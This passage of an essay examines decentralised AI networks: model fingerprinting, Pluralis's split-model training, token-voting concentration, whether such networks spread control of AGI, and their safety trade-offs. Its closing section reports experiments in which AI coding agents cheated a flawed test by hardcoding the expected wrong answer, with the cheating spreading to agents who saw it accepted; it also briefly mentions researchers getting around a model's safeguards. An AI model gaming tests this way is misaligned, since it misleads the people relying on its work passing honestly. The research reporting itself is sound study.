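A match identifies a copy but doesn't make anyone pay. Under OML 1.0, a licensed host signs an agreement, puts up a deposit and reports every use of the model. Independent checkers then send secret questions to the host's public service. If the service gives the expected answer and the host hasn't reported that use, the host loses its deposit.

If a host hides a share α of its uses, the probability of catching it with n questions is 1 − (1 − α)^n. A host that hides 10% has a 12% chance of escaping detection after 20 questions and a 0.5% chance after 50. If further training has erased 23% of the pairs, its chance of escaping after 50 questions rises to about 2%.

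This can work well for hosts that want to keep their licence, but someone who obtains a leaked copy has no deposit to lose. Fingerprints can help the owner prove that the model was stolen, but they don't recover it. The owner would have to find the person, persuade a court that the matches show copying, and collect the damages, possibly in another country. A company that uses the model only internally has no public service for the checkers to query.

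### Pluralis's model in pieces

Pluralis, a research lab founded by Alexander Long, had raised $7.6 million by March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that volunteers can't afford to train the largest models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, unless they can later earn money from them. If nobody can obtain a full copy of a model, customers have to use it through the network, which can charge them and share the revenue with the volunteers. The code and training data could still be public.

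As in Macrocosmos's Orion-100B test, each machine holds only a few neighbouring layers, called a stage. But a participant could copy every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To stop this, Long and colleagues regularly change neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out.

Suppose each stage simply multiplies its input by one number:

| | Stage 1 multiplies by | Stage 2 multiplies by | Combined effect |
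|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| After the first change (×2, ÷2) | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| After the second change (×5, ÷5) | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Stage 1 copied after the first change, stage 2 after the second | 12 | 1 | 12 |

The working model always multiplies by 60, but the thief's combination multiplies by 12. In a real model, the numbers are large matrices. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next, the network picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, which leaves the product VU unchanged. The participants then delete T.

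In tests on two small language models, 10,000 such changes barely affected performance. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3% and used 10% more graphics memory. A thief with a full set of mismatched stages could try to retrain them to fit together, but in the tests this took at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. Long and colleagues ran all these tests as simulations on single machines.

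### How many colluders would defeat it

Participants know the latest change to their own stage, so they can match copies that are one change apart. To get the whole model, colluders therefore need a machine in every stage at some point during three consecutive steps, a step being the time between two changes. If they control a share p of all machines and the network keeps R copies of each of S stages, their chance of succeeding in any three consecutive steps is (1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S.

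With ten copies of each stage, the formula gives these chances:

| Machines controlled by colluders | Model with 7 stages | Model with 30 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 12,000 | About 3 in a billion billion |
| 10% | 74% | 27% |

If changes come every 30 seconds, colluders with 1% of the machines would need about four days on average to capture a seven-stage model. A 30-stage model would be safe from them, but a group with 10% would probably capture it within minutes. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, but by their own formula even 90% honest participation may not be enough to prevent capture.

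The formula assumes the network randomly reassigns machines at every step, which helps the colluders. Long and colleagues recommend keeping machines in one stage and making newcomers wait, both of which would make the attack much harder. But a group can hide its size by registering machines under different names.

### What Pluralis has trained

Pluralis has completed three large public runs, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*:

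| Model | Date | Training text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 531.8 billion |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion |

More than 1,700 consumer graphics processors took part in the first run, and Pluralis described the third as a systems test. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report on the second run and give a rounder total of 500 billion tokens. The model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters, and 330 contributor machines joined its training over 40 days. Most were consumer machines on ordinary internet connections, far cheaper than the hardware Covenant expected. The training error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, and the network got 63% as much training out of its processors as a data centre would.

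Avraham and colleagues don't say what the run cost, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 tokens a second for each trillion operations a second of capacity. This implies a capacity roughly equal to that of 40 Nvidia H100s. Renting 40 H100s for 40 days at $2.50 an hour each would cost just under $100,000. By the usual formula, the run used about a nineteenth as much computation as was used for Covenant-72B.

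Contributors probably supplied only a small part of the computing power. At one point during the run, Pluralis showed on its public dashboard that its own machines were providing 92%. The share may have been different at other times, as people joined and left.

Pluralis also ran the first and last of the seven stages itself, decided who could join, and stored saved copies of the other stages for newcomers to download. Pluralis could evidently collect the whole model, although no contributor could. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

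The run probably didn't use the cancelling changes either. It used AdamW, a standard method for updating weights, which Long and colleagues avoided because it keeps records that their changes would make invalid. Pluralis has trained a model in pieces over the internet and separately simulated a way to protect the pieces, but it hasn't yet shown both together at this size.

Pluralis-13B went a little further towards shared operation, with machines passing their results directly to one another. But Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes a central directory that the machines use to find each other, and the directory runs on machines that Pluralis owns.

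### What a part-owner would get

| | Sentient | Pluralis |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Run a downloaded copy under a licence | Send questions through the network |
| Income | A planned share of what users pay | A planned share of what users pay |
| Votes | Planned, with a foundation in charge for now | Planned, with Pluralis in charge for now |
| Changing or stopping the model | Anyone with a copy can change it, and nobody can recall every copy | No single participant can change all of it, and it stops if every copy of one stage is lost |

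Sentient's part-owners could inspect the model and keep using it if the foundation closed, but they would struggle to collect from people who didn't want to pay. Pluralis's part-owners could collect income much more reliably, because customers couldn't get the same model elsewhere, but they would give up the right to take a copy if they left. If a majority raised prices or made the model worse, the others could only sell their share or start again. Long and colleagues also warn that nobody could inspect the Pluralis model's weights for safety problems.

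Sentient has tried joint ownership with Dobby, which it presents as its first "loyal" AI model. People who joined a fingerprinting campaign would share ownership of Dobby, according to a press release carried by DL News. They would receive an NFT, a unique token that works like a numbered certificate, which they could use to claim ownership and fingerprints. More than 700,000 people reportedly took part, according to IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia. That is about 28 times the number of secret pairs in Nasery and colleagues' largest experiment, so giving each owner a separate pair would require far more pairs than anyone has shown to be possible.

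Sentient's press release also describes a different kind of loyalty, to a community's principles. IQ.wiki reports that the company trained Dobby to be "pro-crypto and pro-freedom". Training can give a model such a leaning, but anyone with the weights can train it out. If a community sets its principles by one vote per token, the model will mainly reflect the principles of the largest holders.

Sentient has a separate tradable token, SENT, for the GRID, its network of models, agents and data sources. IndieBuidl's *Sentient Project In‑Depth Research Report* (2026) gave 21 January 2026 as the token's launch date and described the GRID as live, with more than 100 models and other tools. But *Sentient*, from the anonymous scorecard Own Your Mind, stated that the main network had not opened and that revenue was zero, despite $85 million from investors. Neither source is strong. There is little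 public evidence that Dobby's part-owners have received any income.

Pluralis has also promised more than it has delivered. In *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, Long (2024) proposed giving participants part of a model and a say in its governance. Pluralis' *A Third Path* adds that they would earn money when people use the model. Pluralis doesn't appear to have issued a token. Contributors to Pluralis-8B could see a score for their work and their rank among participants.

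## Would such networks spread control of AGI?

Montes and Goertzel expected networks of cooperating AI services to lead to an AGI that no company owned. In about 2018, Goertzel told VentureBeat that either giant corporations in league with government agencies would control superhuman AI or a broad sample of the world's people would develop it together, and that he saw no other possibility.

There are others, including public laboratories and companies that publish their models' weights, so a case against corporate control isn't yet a case for token networks. That case needs three premises:

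1. AGI will arise from many narrow services working together.
2. An open network can keep up with the leading companies.
3. Spreading a network's tokens spreads control over it.

If AGI comes from one large model, or from a company that builds it years before the network does, a share in the network won't bring much control over it. And if a few people hold most of the votes, a successful network would give them control of AGI instead of a company.

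### AGI from many narrow services

The argument for the first premise is that no team is good at everything, so a program that can hire other programs to do what it can't can do more than any one team's program. Goertzel told VentureBeat that SingularityNET would be an "API of APIs", in which the developers of language, vision and reasoning programs would vote on how each kind should communicate. He didn't want a committee of experts to set the formats, because the formats might need to change within months.

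The fullest version of the idea came from outside the token projects, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He pointed out that AI research is itself a collection of tasks that AI can take over. Suppose a hospital needs a program to read a new kind of scan. One service collects examples, another designs and trains a model, and a third tests it. The finished program only reads scans, but the system that made it could also have made a program that checks contracts or spots crop diseases. Once such a system can produce a service for any need, the whole has general intelligence even though each part does one job. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. In his conference slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the "C", for "comprehensive", fills the role of the "G", for "general",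 in AGI.

This only partly supports the premise. In Drexler's model, generality comes from automated research, whereas services on SingularityNET's marketplace pay one another for tasks they can already do. A payment from a translation program to a speech program doesn't improve either one or create a new program. Drexler's argument also works just as well if one company owns all the services.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a similar possibility, which they call "patchwork AGI", in *Distributional AGI Safety*, citing Drexler as well as Montes and Goertzel. In their example, one agent organises a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. None could have produced the report alone. The network would count as AGI once groups like this could routinely do what no single agent could across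 a wide enough range of tasks. It might have no clear date of arrival and no central organiser.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable model costs too much for most jobs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 requests a day. A top model costs 10 cents per request, and a specialist model that can handle 900 of them costs 1 cent per request. Sending everything to the top model costs $100, while dividing the work costs $19. But if finding, paying and checking the specialist costs more than 9 cents a request, the saving disappears. They therefore expect the network to stay sparse if agents remain awkward to use, and to grow very quickly if common standards make them easier to use.

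Montes and Goertzel complained in 2019 that AI lacked such standards. Large companies, rather than token projects, have since supplied some of them. Tomašev and colleagues name Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. A company can also divide work among its own models without finding, paying and checking strangers.

Single models now do many of the jobs that SingularityNET's founders expected separate services to do. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

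In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which Goertzel has chaired, compared these statements with the evidence. Neither man had given a definition or a test, and researchers have never agreed on one. Astra's scores were high but uneven. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks done at a computer's command line. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, it scored 99.9% when the test software preserved its reasoning between requests and 62.7% on the standard setup. The AI critic Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They would treat success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence.

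Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition, but the premise is doubtful either way. A single company's model came close enough to AGI for people to dispute whether it qualifies, and it did so without relying on narrow services hired on an open market.

AGI could turn out to be a patchwork of models and agents, as the premise predicts, without control of it spreading at all. Supporters can fairly say that the best AI work no longer comes from one model. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took two. According to the company, a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, and its researchers then used Astra to put it into a formal version and check it. But both models belong to OpenAI. A group's agents may also be copies of one base model, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage because it makes the agents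 less likely to work at cross purposes. Even if a thousand such agents had a thousand owners, they would all depend on whoever controlled that model.

### Keeping up with the leading companies

Goertzel's own account of inequality, borrowed from Per Molander's book *The Anatomy of Inequality*, explains why keeping up is hard. Suppose a bet costs $1,000 and pays back $3,000 half the time, for an average gain of $500. Someone with only $1,000 may sensibly refuse, because they have an even chance of losing everything on the first try. Someone with $20,000 can take the bet again and again, so their lead grows even if nobody cheats.

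Training a leading model is a bet of this kind. Goertzel concluded that networks can't win under the existing rules and have to change them, partly by creating their own kinds of money. New tokens do let a project pay people before it has customers. But at July 2026 prices, a year of new TAO was worth nearly $250 million, less than 1% of the roughly $30 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI site. Miners also have to sell their tokens for ordinary money to buy chips and electricity, so the network still depends on the existing economy. Molander's argument also applies inside a token network, because a large holder can afford to back ten risky new services and lose on nine of them, while a small holder can't.

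Goertzel compares the struggle with that of Linux, the free operating system, against corporate software. The comparison is more encouraging for writing code than for training models. A volunteer can improve Linux on a laptop, and each new copy costs almost nothing, but every large training run needs expensive chips. Covenant-72B used thousands of times less computation than the newest leading models.

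Data may offer networks a better chance, because hospitals and other institutions hold a lot of it that the leading companies can't simply collect. But Singh and colleagues point out that a drug company won't pay for patient records until it knows they are useful, and the hospital can't show them first because the company could copy them. They add that encryption that allows computing on hidden data is slow, and is harder to use when the records come from several hospitals with different keys. They favour decentralised AI, but think blockchain projects have mostly concentrated on the money and left many of these problems alone. Ocean, the project that tried hardest to build a market for data, has attracted very few orders.

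On talent, Goertzel conceded to VentureBeat that "we're small potatoes in the AI world" and said they needed to build a huge community. Open contests are probably the best way for a network to find good engineers it could never hire. Bittensor's Teutonic contest, for example, produced a model that outscored the much larger Covenant-72B. But a network can't easily keep the people it finds, as Covenant AI's departure showed.

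Demand from people who only want the AI is weaker still. A company's customers help pay for its next model, but the networks have so far relied mainly on investors and newly created tokens, and few can show much revenue from such users.

Training methods improve and hardware gets cheaper, so a network may still be able to build in a few years what only the leading companies can build today. The main question is whether this delay matters. If AGI spreads through the economy slowly, as electricity did, a network that is three years behind could still give many people a share in it. If the first owner of AGI can use it to pull further ahead, three years could be decisive. Drexler's model gives a reason to expect the second outcome, because a company that automates AI research improves the process that produced its lead.

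### Borrowing models instead of training them

The best reply to doubts about whether networks can keep up is that they don't have to train their own models. A network's members can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it for customers. The network then avoids most of the cost of training and benefits from research that somebody else paid for.

But if a model's weights are published, most of the spreading happens before the network gets involved. Seger and colleagues quote the company Stability AI, which said its image generator Stable Diffusion would "empower billions of people to create stunning art within seconds". A company could also keep that promise by selling access, since it only concerns using the model. Publishing the weights also gives people the power to change the model, and they don't need a token for that.

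A network can still help people use large models, which most people can't run at home because the models need several expensive processors. It can connect them with someone who has the hardware, pay that person, and use fingerprints like TOPLOC's to check that they ran the right model. Ordinary cloud companies also rent out open-weight models, though, and many customers will find those services easier to use. The network's distinctive advantage is that it has hosts in many places, so if one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another.

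Hosting a model also doesn't give the network control over the next one. Token holders can vote on prices and rewards, but the developer chose the training data, wrote the licence and will decide whether to publish a successor. If the developer stops publishing models, the network's members can adapt the last version, but they would need their own training run for anything much better.

As a way to spread the power to change AI, open weights therefore compete with token networks as much as they help them. Open weights work immediately and for people who own no tokens. But they don't provide income for contributors, which is the problem Sentient and Pluralis set out to solve.

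### Many token holders, few decision-makers

Goertzel warned early on about concentrated token ownership. He told VentureBeat that Bitcoin and Ethereum were oligopolies controlled by a few large holders, and that SingularityNET's economic design would prevent this. He has also written that decentralisation is "not intrinsically a good thing", and he accepts strong central teams provided none of them is locked in. This standard is sensible because a network with a powerful founder can still spread control if its members can replace him.

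Whether they can do so depends on how token voting works in practice, and there is good evidence on this from other DAOs, many of them in finance. In *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) examined 21 DAOs that vote on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders in these DAOs have to delegate their votes, to themselves or someone else, before anyone can cast them. The researchers excluded tokens in the accounts of exchanges and smart contracts, which mostly can't vote. In 17 of the 21 DAOs, fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the voting power, and in 12 of them three or fewer did.

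| DAO | Token holders | Delegates who together held a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Uniswap (token trading) | 368,193 | 11 |
| Compound (lending) | 208,049 | 6 |
| ENS (names for blockchain addresses) | 64,290 | 19 |
| Gitcoin (grants) | 31,595 | 10 |
| Braintrust (a services network) | 3,962 | 1 |

These figures are from January 2023. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) also found that voting power was highly concentrated in Uniswap and Compound, as well as in two other large DAOs, Aave and Lido.

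Most token holders don't vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), a research review, cites an average turnout of 6.3% in one study and 1% to 2% in the latest votes covered by another. Shareholder turnout at ordinary companies is 70% to 80%. The review also cites an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power.

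Low turnout makes a takeover cheaper. In mid-2024 a trader known as Humpy built up a large holding of Compound's tokens across several wallets, then used it to pass a proposal that moved part of the reserves into a vault the trader controlled. Many members regarded this as an attack.

People who write proposals have an advantage beyond the votes their own tokens give them. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) examined 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot, a website many DAOs use for voting. When a proposal's author voted for an option, its share of the voting power was 58.8 percentage points higher than that of a similar option without the author's support. Being the "yes" option added 27.1 points, and being listed first added 7.7.

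The author's own tokens explain only part of this advantage. In proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing the author's votes cut the advantage from 45.6 points to 29.7, so about two-thirds of it came from other voters. Snapshot normally shows who wrote a proposal, how they voted and which side is winning, so later voters may follow the author or the leading side. Or authors may propose only ideas they already know are popular. The study can't separate these explanations, and the advantage was smaller in the largest finance projects, at 27 to 33 points. Still, the results suggest that the right to make proposals matters a lot, and at SingularityNET only the foundation could call a vote in 2024.

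Token voting has decent defences. Members often discuss proposals for weeks before a vote, so one-sided results don't necessarily mean that they voted without thinking. Large holders lose the most if they wreck the project. ENS required people to choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens, and about 60% of its holders then voted, either directly or through their delegate. Eleven delegates who have to persuade each other are also a broader group than one chief executive.

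These defences are good enough for a lending service, but not for AGI. Goertzel told VentureBeat he wanted AGI "guided by everyone on the planet", but a vote among token holders excludes everyone without tokens, including people who might lose their jobs to the AI. Even if all 368,193 Uniswap holders voted with equal power, they would make up fewer than one in 20,000 of the world's people.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, on which many DAOs run, is one of the best-known critics of token voting. His *Moving beyond coin voting governance* (2021) calls decentralised governance both necessary and dangerous. ForkLog summarises his two main objections as the inequality of token holders, whose interests don't match those of everyone the project affects, and the risk that attackers will buy votes. Someone can borrow tokens for a few days, vote with them and return them without having any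 stake in the result. A trader could even bet on the token's price falling and then vote for something harmful. Balietti and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that some voters held tokens only while a single proposal was open.

In January 2026, Buterin still considered the usual DAO design inefficient and easy to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

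### Better voting rules

Quadratic voting, which gives a holder the square root of their tokens in votes, looks very effective in theory. Suppose one person has 500,000 tokens and 10,000 others have 50 each. The table shows the large holder's share of the vote if everyone votes, and if only 177 of the small holders do, a turnout of 1.77%, which is the rate *New Online Communities* (2023) cites from a study of five DAOs.

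| Rule | Large holder's share, full turnout | Large holder's share, 1.77% of small holders voting |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 50% | 98% |
| Quadratic, one account | 1% | 36% |
| Quadratic, tokens split among four accounts | 2% | 53% |
| One person, one vote | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Quadratic voting almost eliminates the large holder's power if everyone votes. At a realistic turnout, however, the holder still has more than a third of the vote and can get a majority by opening three extra accounts. To limit a large holder's power, quadratic voting therefore needs both good turnout and a way to stop people from using several accounts.

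Proof of personhood is meant to supply the second of these. A system checks that each account belongs to a different human being, for example by examining identity documents, scanning irises or asking existing members to vouch for newcomers. This would allow one vote per person as well as honest quadratic voting. Someone has to run the checks, though, and whoever does so can exclude people or learn who they are. *New Online Communities* explores a less intrusive method, which uses machine learning on anonymous voting records to find accounts that one person probably controls. But friends who vote alike can produce much the same pattern as one person with several accounts.

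Real people can also sell their votes. In the example above, a buyer who paid 200 of the idle members $20 each could outvote everyone else for $4,000. Secret ballots would help, because the buyer couldn't be sure how those members had voted. Buterin has recommended zero-knowledge proofs for privacy in DAOs, and these could let a network count votes without revealing them. Hiding the running total might also weaken the tendency to follow a proposal's author.

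Reputation-weighted voting gives more votes to people with a record of useful work. It has an advantage over token voting because nobody can temporarily borrow a reputation if the system doesn't allow transfers. But reputation is hard to measure. SingularityNET's grants programme ended up rewarding time spent on its platform, and Bittensor's old trust score mostly measured agreement with other validators. Someone has to choose the measure, and the people who already score well will usually want to keep it. Experienced members would also gain formal votes on top of the informal influence they already have.

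Of these remedies, giving each person one vote by secret ballot deals best with concentrated wealth. It is also the remedy that large token holders have the least reason to accept, and under the present rules it could not pass without their votes.

Buterin's essay offers two other approaches. One is to limit what votes can change, which reduces the damage a captured vote can do. The other, which he calls "skin in the game", would make voters bear the consequences of their choices. Limits help protect a treasury, but they are awkward for AGI because people would want to be able to make large changes in an emergency.

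### When a government closes a model

A government can quickly cut people off from a company's AI. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

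Officials issued the order because researchers at Amazon had reported a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials feared that people could use it to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but said the process behind this order was not transparent and fair.

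The government relaxed the ban in stages. After two weeks it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 returned to general use on 30 June, after 18 days, while Mythos 5 remained limited to US organisations with federal approval. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) adds that OpenAI was also temporarily restricting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the government's request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

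This strengthens the argument against depending on one company. Customers outside the United States lost a tool overnight because of a decision they had no say in, and the company's leaders couldn't prevent it. Goertzel had warned of corporations and governments controlling AI together, and in this case a government controlled it through a corporation that disagreed with the decision.

It is a much weaker argument for token networks. No network could have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic had never published the weights. A network could have offered an open-weight model instead, but so could a cloud company in another country, and a customer with enough hardware could have run one itself.

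The networks themselves would also have to survive such an order. A permissionless network doesn't check its users' nationality, so it would have to start doing so or break the law, and its founders and larger operators are often easy to identify. A government could begin with the organisations that a network relies on, such as the foundation that halted Bittensor in 2024, Cloudflare in the case of Covenant's training run, or Pluralis itself. A network of anonymous hosts in many countries, each with a full copy of a model, would be much harder to close, even if the government's fears about the model were justified.

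## Would an AI network without an owner be safer?

A network that no government can close could protect people from a bad decision by a regulator or a chief executive. It could also keep a dangerous model running after almost everyone wants it stopped. The safety debate is largely about which of these dangers is greater.

### The case for having no owner

Anyone who takes over a company that keeps its models private gets all of them at once. Singh and colleagues argue that dividing responsibility among many organisations makes it less likely that one compromised part will cause a catastrophe. In such a network, a thief, a rogue executive or a government would have to take over many hosts instead of one company.

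Buterin (2025) adds in *d/acc* that the people in charge of safety can be the source of the danger. He cites Covid, which he thinks government-funded research may have caused, and the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus was airborne.

In *Import AI 351*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2023) describes nine Twitter polls that Buterin ran. In each one, most voters preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting one group monopolise it. However, Buterin's followers aren't a fair sample of the public, and the polls offered a delay as the alternative to monopoly, not a network without an owner.

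Supporters also expect many people to inspect an open system and find its faults. That works reasonably well for smart contracts, which programmers can read, but less well for a model's weights, because nobody can spot a hidden fault by reading billions of numbers. Sellers on SingularityNET usually keep their weights private anyway, and Pluralis's design would stop anyone from seeing a whole model. Public code also didn't prevent people from installing the malicious package that led to Bittensor's 2024 halt.

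In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls a visit in 2000 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building AGI. Yudkowsky wanted Goertzel's company to consider stopping, or at least to think very hard about how to make AGI good for everyone. Goertzel carried on, and has since argued that an AGI shaped by people all over the world would have better values than one built for a few companies or armies.

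Token voting favours large holders, and a marketplace treats a fraudster's payment the same as anyone else's. Wide participation brings in more values, but somebody still has to decide which of them the AI should follow.

### Carlson's ledger

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) gives a much more detailed, 11-part plan for using blockchains to make AGI safe. Each important piece of hardware or software would have its own identity code, and a blockchain would record every use of it. Smart contracts could block a component's activation or shut it down remotely.

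Suppose an AGI keeps doubling the server time it requests. Under Carlson's plan, it would have to pay with special tokens that check whether it has complied with safety agreements. If it hadn't, the purchase would fail. Carlson compares these checks to the series of tests a living cell must pass before it can divide.

Carlson expects AGI to improve itself too fast for people to supervise, so other AGIs would have to supervise it. The key to building each new generation would be locked on a blockchain, and perhaps 500 existing AGIs would have to agree to release it.

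This would work only if the AGIs failed independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of having gone wrong, and two-thirds must approve a release. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that 334 or more of the 500 have gone wrong is practically zero. If all 500 are copies of one model with the same possible fault, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single AGI.

Carlson's network wouldn't be open to everyone either. Users would need licences and verified identities, and the most sensitive programs would run on private ledgers. Carlson argues that if anyone can use AGI, somebody will misuse it, because some people are malicious, and that wider access makes destructive use more likely. The argument is sound but leaves out how that danger compares with misuse by a central owner. Carlson also worries about central owners, and wants private licensing because a state system could serve special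 interests.

The plan defines moral behaviour as avoiding force and fraud. Carlson acknowledges that this would not stop an AI that was extremely good at persuading people to agree to things.

### What is harder without an owner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the risks of sharing AI research in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, and that it could keep a small group from monopolising advanced AI as easily. His main worry was the period just before superhuman AI. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If everyone has the same code, the lead disappears, and anyone who stops to test falls behind.

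Tokens can add to this pressure. Imagine that a Bittensor validator tests miners with 100 programming tasks, three of which look like attempts to break into someone's computer. A careful miner refuses those three and scores 97, while a careless one scores 100. If the top scorer takes the whole reward, the careful miner earns nothing. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same problem in agent markets, where safety checks take time and computing power. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more.

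A network could instead reward caution by giving points for correct refusals. Bittensor's formula allows this, but the validators would have to agree on which requests should be refused.

Screening users is also difficult. Singh and colleagues admit that attacks are harder to handle without a central authority, and that anonymity lets people corrupt a system without being held accountable. They propose "super-nodes", powerful computers that would enforce the rules. Whoever ran these computers would have some of the authority the network was supposed to avoid.

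Buterin favours spreading power, but he thinks many supporters of decentralised AI think too little about defence. If attacking is easier than defending, giving everyone the same tools leads either to a catastrophe or to one group taking permanent control as everyone's protector. He therefore wants to speed up technologies that mainly protect people, such as better computer security and early detection of new viruses.

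For an emergency, he suggests a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. No one could exempt a favoured company or army, because the same signatures would cover every chip.

Such a pause would stop a training run like Covenant's, which used data-centre processors, but not the consumer machines that joined Pluralis's runs, because Buterin would exempt consumer hardware. He regards the pause as a stopgap, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

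### A service that helps attackers

Suppose a service on one of these networks searches software for security flaws, and companies use it to repair their programs. Then a researcher discovers that criminals are using it to break into hospitals.

| | SingularityNET | Bittensor | A company with private weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the service | The foundation can remove it from the website, but skilled buyers can still find it in the registry | The subnet's owner can close its website | The company can withdraw it |
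| Stop its pay | Buyers can stop signing payment notes | Validators can score the miner at zero, and the triumvirate can cut off the subnet's new TAO | The company can refuse customers |
| Repair the model | The seller | The miner | The company |
| Warn users | The foundation or the seller can post a notice | The subnet's owner can post a notice | The company can contact its customers |
| Stop copies | No one | No one | Rarely necessary unless the weights have leaked |

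On SingularityNET, removing the service from the website would deter ordinary customers but probably not the criminals, who could keep signing payment notes that the escrow contract would keep accepting. The seller could train the model to refuse attacks or turn away suspicious customers. But a seller who is anonymous or likes the extra business may do neither, and nobody else could retrain the model because nobody else has its weights.

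Bittensor has stronger tools. If validators with more than half the stake gave the miner a score of zero, clipping would cut its pay to zero even if other validators scored it higher. But validators see the answers to their own tests and may not see what criminals ask, so someone would have to tell them about the misuse. The triumvirate could also cut off new TAO for the whole subnet, but that would punish its honest miners too. Neither step would stop criminals from paying the miner directly.

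If the criminals have downloaded the model, changes to the network no longer affect them. They can run the old version privately and train away its refusals. Sentient's fingerprints could identify a copy on a public website, but not one on a criminal's own computer. Pluralis's approach is more promising here, because nobody would have a complete copy, and the model would stop running if every host of one stage withdrew.

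A company can act much faster than a network without an owner, but its decision affects everyone who uses its models. When Anthropic disabled two models for all customers in June 2026, people who used them to defend their systems lost access. If a dozen hosts decide separately, some will probably keep serving hospitals' security staff, and some may also keep serving criminals.

Which arrangement is safer in this case depends on how quickly people repair flaws. If the service finds 100 flaws in hospital software and the hospitals fix all of them within a day, wide access may do more good than harm. If they fix only 90, attackers can exploit the other ten. For a model that helped people make a biological weapon, there might be no quick repair, so the ability to withdraw the model would matter far more.

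### Cheating that spreads among agents

A market of AI agents can also go wrong without criminals. Vaid (2026), of Harvard Business School, tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, but that total counts some agents once for each round they took part in, so there were at most about 12,400 different ones.

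The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program contained a mistake, as if a test of addition expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or report the mistake. A dishonest agent could break the instructions by adding a special rule that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In one experiment with teams, agents could read the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

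Many agents still cheated after a cheat was caught. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but the record also contained a program that passed the test, which no honest program could do.

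Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One agent in each network always cheated. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, without showing them any teammates' work. Of those whose first problem had come with an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record.

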